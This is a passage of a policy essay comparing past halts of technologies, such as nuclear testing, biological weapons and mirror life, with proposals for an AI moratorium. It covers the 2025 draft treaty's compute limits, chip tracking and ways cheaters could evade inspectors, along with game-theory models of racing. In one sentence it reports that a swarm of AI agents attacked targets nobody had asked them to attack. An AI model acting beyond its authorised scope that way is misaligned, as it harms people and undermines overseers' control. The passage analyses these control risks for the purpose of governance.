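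Mirror life is probably the easiest possible case for restraint. Oehm says that mirror bacteria are dangerous and not very useful, and that the useful mirror molecules are not very dangerous. The halt is also less than two years old, and nobody is yet able to break it. Still, it shows that scientists can turn against one of their own goals before an accident forces them to.

### Nuclear power and the harm a halt can do

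Italy closed its nuclear power stations after a referendum in 1987, and Germany shut its last three reactors in 2023. The electricity had to come from somewhere else, often from coal, which pollutes the air. In 2007 the researchers Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that European coal power caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, compared with about 3 for gas and less than 0.1 for nuclear. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. Replacing it with coal would therefore cost about

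8 × 25 = 200 lives a year,

and replacing it with gas about 24. Cleaner modern plants would lower both figures.

The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the effects of Germany closing about half its nuclear capacity in response to the Fukushima accident. They used hourly data on power plants to estimate how the grid would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The total cost was about $12 billion a year, far more than even the highest estimates of what Germany saved in accident risk and waste disposal.

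AI Impacts estimates that restricting nuclear power causes 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year in the countries that restricted it, which is consistent with the German figure but much less carefully worked out. In 2005, UN agencies and the governments most affected projected that Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident, would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. Estimates that include the rest of Europe are several times higher. If the total is 4,000, Germany's closures caused about as many deaths in four years as Chernobyl eventually will.

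The United States never banned nuclear power, but utilities almost stopped ordering plants in the 1970s. Korzekwa blames safety regulation for a tenfold rise in construction costs, while other researchers also blame slower growth in electricity demand and falling productivity at construction sites. Korzekwa adds that companies had less chance to learn how to build plants cheaply because they built fewer of them. Geoengineering has a similar problem, since opponents say nobody has shown it to be safe but also oppose the experiments that could do so. A moratorium that ends only when a technology is proven safe needs to allow the research that could prove it.

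These deaths are a good argument against halting a technology whose worst accident does less harm than the everyday use of its substitute, but they don't show that halts are harmful in general. The danger from nuclear power also grows roughly in line with the number of plants, so regulators can tolerate an occasional failure. If a single failure could kill everyone, 1,100 deaths a year would be a much weaker objection to a halt.

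### Whether a halted technology catches up suddenly

Matthew Barnett worried that AI progress would be very fast after a pause ended, because chips would have improved in the meantime. Researchers call this stored-up potential "overhang". AI Impacts looked for it in other technologies, using several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and output over time. It looked for steady progress, then a pause with an outside cause, then rapid growth back to the old trend because some important input had improved during the pause.

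The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and it did not properly resume until 1963, when someone first broke the record with a jet engine. Jet engines had been developed for aircraft in the meantime. Over the next two years the record rose extremely fast, though it did not quite reach the old trend. Hardly anyone was spending money on the record, so developers of a more valuable technology might have adopted an advance like the jet engine sooner and more gradually.

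Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators also paused and then advanced suddenly, but technical problems within those fields caused the pauses. Prohibition is a rare example of a ban that a government later reversed completely. Americans drank less after it ended in 1933 than they had before 1920, which does not suggest that alcohol suddenly became cheaper, although good price data are missing.

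AI Impacts suggests several reasons why technologies rarely catch up after a halt. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Recombinant DNA research, for example, still has stricter rules than before 1974. Investors and students move to other fields during a halt, and training new students takes years. A halt can also slow progress in the inputs an industry uses if that industry was one of their main buyers, as AI companies are for advanced chips.

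The AI Impacts search leaves out a case that points the other way. After the nuclear test moratorium ended in 1961, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year. Their weapons laboratories had kept their staff and budgets during the pause and had new designs ready. This is not quite the pattern AI Impacts looked for, because the number of tests doesn't measure how good the weapons were. Still, it suggests that catch-up depends on what stops. If a moratorium stops only the final step while preparations continue, a burst of activity afterwards is likely. A halt that disperses the people and money makes a burst much less likely, but it also makes the technology harder to restart.

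### Where restraint held

| Halt | Who wanted the technology | Who stopped it | How others checked | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biologists | The same biologists | Informally, within a small field | 7 months, until safety rules replaced it |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Weapons laboratories | US, Soviet and British leaders | Seismographs, air samples | 34 months, until the Soviet Union resumed |
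| Test ban, 1963 | Weapons laboratories | The same three governments | As above, but only for tests they could detect | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Governments without the bomb | Those governments, under pressure from the great powers | International inspectors | Still in force; North Korea left |
| Biological weapons, 1969–75 | Armed forces | Nixon, then a treaty | No inspections | Still in force; the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
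| Germline editing, 2015 | Some researchers and start-ups | Scientists and legislators | Clinic licensing, funders, journals | Still in place; He broke it in 2018 |
| Mirror life, 2024 | A few synthetic biologists | Scientists, then funders | Funding rules | Still in place, but nobody can make it yet |

The Soviet record on two treaties suggests that bans hold better when other countries can detect violations. The Soviet government signed the partial nuclear test ban in 1963 and the biological weapons treaty in 1972. It complied with the test ban, which other countries could monitor from outside its borders, but broke the biological weapons treaty, which they could not monitor that way. These are only two cases, and Soviet leaders may also have valued biological weapons more than atmospheric nuclear tests. But the negotiators in 1963 clearly understood the problem of detection, since they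 gave up on banning underground tests, which they could not reliably detect.

Verification mattered less where people had little reason to cheat. In nearly every halt that lasted, the people who gave something up had a substitute for it. Weapons designers could test underground instead of in the atmosphere, couples could screen embryos instead of editing them, and Nixon still had nuclear weapons when he gave up biological ones. This is the best objection to the surveys, because it means they mostly show people forgoing what they could do without. But governments can sometimes make a halt easier by supplying the substitute. American protection made it easier for South Korea to give up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, while Pakistan, which had no comparable guarantee against India, built the bomb.

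It also helped that Berg's group acted before an industry existed to resist it, and the opponents of mirror life are trying to do the same. Maas finds that restraint by a single country or company was easier when a project was long and uncertain, earned nothing along the way, and belonged to one institution that could cancel it, and that public aversion also helped. He considers these features weak or absent in AI. Supporters of a halt to AI largely agree. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues for building the means to carry out a halt, but concedes that past cases often involved technologies with "modest short-term benefits".

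None of these halts required the leading country or company to permanently give up something it believed would decide its future. Baruch's plan, which failed, came closest to requiring this. The United States and the Soviet Union later limited their weapons by treaty, but each kept enough to destroy the other.

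## How both sides use the precedents in the dispute over an AI moratorium

A worldwide halt to advanced AI would require much the same of the leading countries as Baruch's plan would have in 1946. They would have to stop before building a technology that some of their leaders expect to decide the future, and let outsiders check that they had stopped.

Both sides cite nuclear history. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that analysts have compared AI to electricity, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed. People who want to race to develop AI cite the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the US energy secretary called the race "Manhattan Project 2". People who want limits on AI cite the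 Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors.

### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The AI laboratories carried on training.

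In October 2025 the institute published a second statement, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Because the prohibition would end when those conditions are met, it is in effect a moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders went further on 23 September 2026 with a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban would rule out even a system that everyone agreed was safe. On the same day, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

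In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues for slowing AI development without stopping it. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, he writes, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with China.

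Amodei's sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also block the training or release of a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching gain in safety. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

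Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with the limits rising as safety methods improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it.

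| Proposal | What stops | Who enforces it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | The laboratories, or governments if they refuse | After six months or more |
| Statement, 2025 | Superintelligence | Not specified | When scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| Draft treaty, 2025 (described below) | Large training runs and some research | The United States, China and their partners | When conditions are met, perhaps after decades |
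| Sanders bill, 2026 | Superintelligence | A new US department | Never |
| Amodei's principles, 2026 | Models that outrun their safeguards | Government agencies | Case by case |
| OpenAI's limits, 2026 | Models above an agreed level of ability | Not specified | The limits rise over time |

The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections made a safety law more likely. But at the start of December 2026, the measures closest to becoming law were tighter controls on exports of chips and other technology, which lawmakers were negotiating into a defence bill that had to pass by the end of the year. These controls would slow China while leaving American companies free to continue developing AI.

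### The uses of history in these proposals

Amodei makes the argument from gratitude when he calls AI the latest in a long line of technological miracles. He adds that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He makes a better argument in the November essay, that the odds depend on how carefully people build AI and so are not fixed like those of a dice roll. That fits Irwin's account of the Pacific sailors, who explored into the wind so that it could carry them home. Waiting periods and the power to block a model are meant to give AI developers a similar way back, but these measures work only if somebody is prepared to use them.

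He also thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, so he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's advice to hurry to the harbour and then wait. His argument seems right about safety research but is much weaker about enforcement, since there were fewer advanced chips to find in 2023 and less money at stake.

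Supporters of a halt also appeal to past practice. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that no other field of national security or public safety would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe. The nuclear industry, for example, guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The comparison works for reactors, but not for nuclear weapons. If the risk of nuclear war is between 0.1% and 1% a year, governments have been accepting a chance of about 1 to 10% per decade of a war that might kill billions. Governments therefore sometimes tolerate dangers on this scale when they fear a rival more, though that does not justify running another such risk.

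### How the draft treaty would work

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Their draft, published in November 2025, is the most detailed plan for the kind of prohibition demanded in the 2025 statement. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join, and both would sit on its executive council.

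The treaty would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring. Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones above the limit.

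To enforce the moratorium, governments would have to know where the chips are. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through supply records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the monitored sites, because nobody yet has a reliable way to check remotely what a chip is doing. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later show whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one.

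We can check how much a hidden cluster of 16 chips could do. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, and a well-run cluster might reach half of that. To reach the banned threshold, 16 chips would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

which is about four years. They would reach the lower threshold, where monitoring starts, in about two weeks. So one small cluster is little threat, but if somebody secretly linked a hundred of them, the time to reach the banned threshold would also fall to about two weeks.

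Better algorithms weaken the cap too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate it falls a hundredfold in just over four years, and a run small enough to escape all monitoring could then match one that the treaty bans today. They therefore want to restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating easier to hide, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to watch through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work.

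The halt has no end date. Conditions for lifting it might include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, and each addition would make the halt harder to end.

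The draft treaty also depends on an early start. Scher and colleagues explain that controls on training are not enough once somebody has trained a system that could do catastrophic harm or largely automate AI research. Governments would then also have to police how people run existing models, which is more intrusive. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was already progressing faster mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. If he is right, a treaty with only the 2025 limits may come too late.

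### A game in which countries prefer to stop

Critics of a moratorium often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped. Roussel and colleagues built a mathematical model to test that description. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement.

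In the model, two countries each choose once whether to race or pause. The result depends on five quantities:

- C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, compared with a gain of 1 from winning safely.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A country that loses to a safe winner receives 1 − W.
- Δ is the leader's head start in capability.
- σ is uncertainty about the technology. The larger it is, the less a head start matters.
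- s is the chance that the winner keeps control of its system. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

If both countries race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing while the other country pauses multiplies a country's odds of winning by e^((1−s)/σ).

Take two equally advanced countries (Δ = 0), a winner who takes everything (W = 1) and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1). If both do the same, each wins half the time. If only one races, its odds improve by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5, so it wins 82% of the time. Now suppose that losing control is five times as bad as winning is good (C = 5). A country that races alone can expect

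0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5) ≈ 0.08.

The same method gives the other results for one country:

| Its choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Race | 0.08 | −0.33 |

For each country, pausing is much better than racing if its rival pauses, but racing is slightly less bad if its rival races. The situation is therefore stable if both countries pause or if both race, and which happens depends on what each expects the other to do.

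This holds for any C between about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, each country races whatever the other does, as the critics say. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races, because racing itself adds too much danger. Both limits fall if winning brings a smaller advantage, to about 0.8 and 5.9 at W = 0.7.

A pause is harder to reach when the rivals are unequal. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader would pause, whatever its rival did, once C passed about 1.4. But the follower would keep racing until C reached 3.6, because racing against a leader that has paused raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Wanting both a large American lead and Chinese agreement to a halt is therefore difficult to reconcile, because the lead reduces China's reasons to agree.

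The model refutes the claim that racing must always be in a country's interest. It is less useful as a guide to a real moratorium, because when both countries "pause" in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk, and takes the full prize. That is closer to Amodei's pacing with perfect safeguards than to a treaty under which nobody builds it for decades.

The model also uses the same C for both countries, but real leaders may disagree about the danger, and the one who fears it less determines how fast both move. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, and cite polls, expert statements, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and international summits on the subject. But President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, so official concern can also fall quickly.

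### When restraint helps and when it backfires

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler numbers. He works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You then have a reason to rush if the rival is going to, but if the rival will wait, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which a better chance of shaping the future may not justify.

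He compares this to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each prefers the stag but will settle for a hare if he expects the other to give up on the stag. Someone who insists that the rival will cheat can therefore help bring about the race he fears.

Whether a country should rush or wait depends on what it thinks of its rival. Suppose it values a future under its own leadership at 1 and extinction at 0. If it values a future in which neither side dominates at 0.6, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and rushing alone is worth 0.5, so it should wait. If it thinks the rival's victory would be as bad as extinction, it might value the shared future at only 0.5. Waiting is then worth 0.45, so it has a reason to rush even if the rival can be trusted to wait.

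Carlsmith argues for restraint mainly because safety research takes time. If there is a realistic chance that humanity survives only by slowing down, he argues, then refusing ever to slow down amounts to planning to die in that case. He wants governments to "build the brakes" now so that they can stop if the evidence gets worse.

A company or country can restrain itself without anyone's agreement. If it is ahead, it can use its lead for safety work, but only for as long as the lead lasts. If it drops out of the race, it gets more time, but the others continue without it. Carlsmith is more hopeful about national regulation, because governments already exist to solve coordination problems between companies. He thinks it is reasonable to demand a safety case from an AI developer that is at least as detailed as one from a nuclear power station. No comparable authority exists between countries,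 and he isn't sure that anyone should want one.

He sees several ways restraint could do more harm than good. It could concentrate power in whoever controls the permitted AI development, or give authoritarian governments an advantage. A badly designed halt could provoke a backlash without improving safety, or let progress build up and arrive all at once when the halt ends. He also rejects the view that safety researchers should give up technical work and campaign only for a halt.

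### Rivals who keep going

Roussel and colleagues quote James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who warned that a halt would give China an enormous advantage. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should protect their lead in computing power.

This is a strong objection to an American pause that China doesn't match, and supporters of the draft treaty accept it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up within about six months. They add that even if both countries halted, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years unless the halt were enforced everywhere. So the treaty starts with both countries, denies chips to countries that don't join, and allows sanctions and then stronger measures to disrupt a forbidden project.

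Those stronger measures might stop a company or a small state, but they are far less credible against China or the United States, because sabotaging a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. If either country openly withdrew from the treaty, the other could do little except race. The treaty therefore has to remain in both countries' interest, which is the condition Roussel and colleagues tried to identify.

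Amodei says a pause is both infeasible and undesirable, which are separate claims. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant party. If he would, the dispute is about enforcement, and better inspections could change his mind. If he would still refuse, because of AI's benefits or because he believes it can be built safely, then China is not the main issue. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would recognise this.

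### Power in the hands of the enforcer

Authorities that can locate every large group of chips, question researchers and forbid lines of study could also use those powers against opponents. The treaty would give the final say to a council that starts with two governments, one of them a dictatorship. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse because it may leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They propose narrow legal powers, openness and shared control as safeguards.

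That reply compares the treaty only with an unregulated race. A national law like the one Amodei outlines would also take some power away from company heads, without creating a joint Chinese and American authority. But it would not bind China, so the choice is partly between a national authority too weak to stop the race and a joint one strong enough to be dangerous.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the decision to the industry and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. The November essay partly answers this objection by giving public agencies the power to block a model. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal, by contrast, relies on agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition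 of democracies* calls for giving authority over the most dangerous systems to a body that includes more than one group of allies. That would probably make decisions slower but easier for outsiders to accept.

Much of the danger may come at the end of a halt, when even one that started with modest powers could create the central authority its critics fear. Carlsmith observes that stopping everyone is easier to organise than approving further progress. To judge whether a new system is safe, an international body might need to see each country's algorithms, and it might end up running the only legal project. The draft treaty lists such a monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting restrictions.

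### What inspectors would miss

Chips are large, expensive and hard to make, so they are easier to control than ideas for better algorithms, which can fit on a sheet of paper. Carlsmith therefore expects algorithms to keep improving, making any chips that escape control more dangerous each year. The treaty restricts research to prevent this, but that looks like its weakest part. Interviews and whistleblowers might expose a project with hundreds of staff, but they are less likely to expose a few loyal researchers in a secret state laboratory. Even the huge Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for years.

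Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty might fail, and that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the halt. Even then, forcing a cheating rival to work slowly with few chips might gain several years. The value of that time depends on whether others use it well.

The voluntary measures of 2026 are even harder to check. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can confirm either date, and that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and is exempt. It also notes that the company had disclosed a delay to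 investors in October, in a document where a false statement carries legal risk. The disclosure is some evidence that the delay was real, but not that it made anyone safer.

OpenAI proposes to measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist has conceded that the figures are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's. Embedded evaluators would be a better check, because they could watch the work as it happens. But Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given them all the promised access, partly to protect trade secrets. If companies in one country find it hard to give access to evaluators they chose themselves, rival governments will find it even harder.

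### The example of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared, so people who want an AI treaty can fairly cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a partial success. But partial success may not be enough for AI. Four countries built nuclear weapons outside the treaty or after leaving it, and the world survived. Scher and colleagues believe that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If they are right, an AI treaty with as many failures would fail completely.

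The treaty also let the leading countries keep their bombs, whereas an AI halt would have to bind the two leaders first. The AI draft answers Boudreaux and colleagues' point about fairness better than Baruch's plan did, because both leaders would stop under the same rules and Scher and colleagues openly list the loss of the American lead as a drawback. But it will be harder to persuade Washington to accept a proposal that China finds fairer for this reason.

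Supporters can answer that the draft doesn't have to last as long as the nuclear treaty has, only until researchers can build superintelligence safely. Carlsmith also thinks that even limited or temporary restraint can make a real difference. Both replies are reasonable if the safety problem can be solved within a few years or decades, but they don't help if it can't, because cheating keeps getting easier.

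### AI and nuclear weapons compared

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Effect on the case for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly private companies | Makes a halt easier within one country |
| What inspectors can count | Uranium and plutonium | Chips, but not algorithms | Helps at first, less each year |
| Speed of change | A bomb still takes kilograms of material | Computation for a given ability falls about threefold a year | Against |
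| Civilian value | Reactors can run on fuel unsuitable for bombs | The same chips and models do useful work | Against |
| Visibility of harm | Obvious since 1945 | Indirect and disputed | Against |
| Release | A bomb stays with its owner | Anyone can copy a published model | For acting early |
| Loss of control | The weapon has no aims of its own | The developer is in as much danger as the rival | For, if leaders believe in the danger |

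Companies build AI, whereas governments build nuclear weapons, and this difference makes a halt easier in some ways. A government can limit its own companies through ordinary law, without surrendering a weapon it already owns. Gibbons adds a democratic reason for doing so. Members of Congress have tried to limit the American president's power to order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies likewise make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. But companies also have investors, few of whom will welcome a long halt. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 was the largest in history, according to The Business Times.

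AI's civilian value is a more serious obstacle. A country can generate nuclear power while inspectors check that it does not enrich uranium to the level a bomb requires. The draft treaty tries to draw a similar line between running existing AI models and training new ones. But countries that gave up the bomb could keep nuclear power, while medical researchers and businesses would lose the better models they expected.

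AI is also less visible than nuclear weapons, which counts against a halt. Everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima, and seismographs in other countries can detect a large nuclear test, but a training run produces no seismic signal. Gibbons points out that the harm from AI comes later, when people use a released model maliciously. She cites two experts who find no nuclear counterpart to releasing such a capability to the public. Once thousands of people have copied a model, no government can recall it. This favours stopping before release, but the evidence of danger is also weakest then.

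The last row of the table gives the best reason to hope for an agreement. A nuclear weapon protects its owner because the owner controls it, so governments kept theirs even while they feared war. An uncontrolled superintelligence would protect nobody, and a leader who expected to lose control would have no reason to build one in secret. But a leader who expected to keep control would consider it more valuable than any bomb. Soviet leaders in 1949 knew that an atomic bomb would explode, but governments now disagree about whether anyone could control a superintelligence, and no experiment so far has settled the question.
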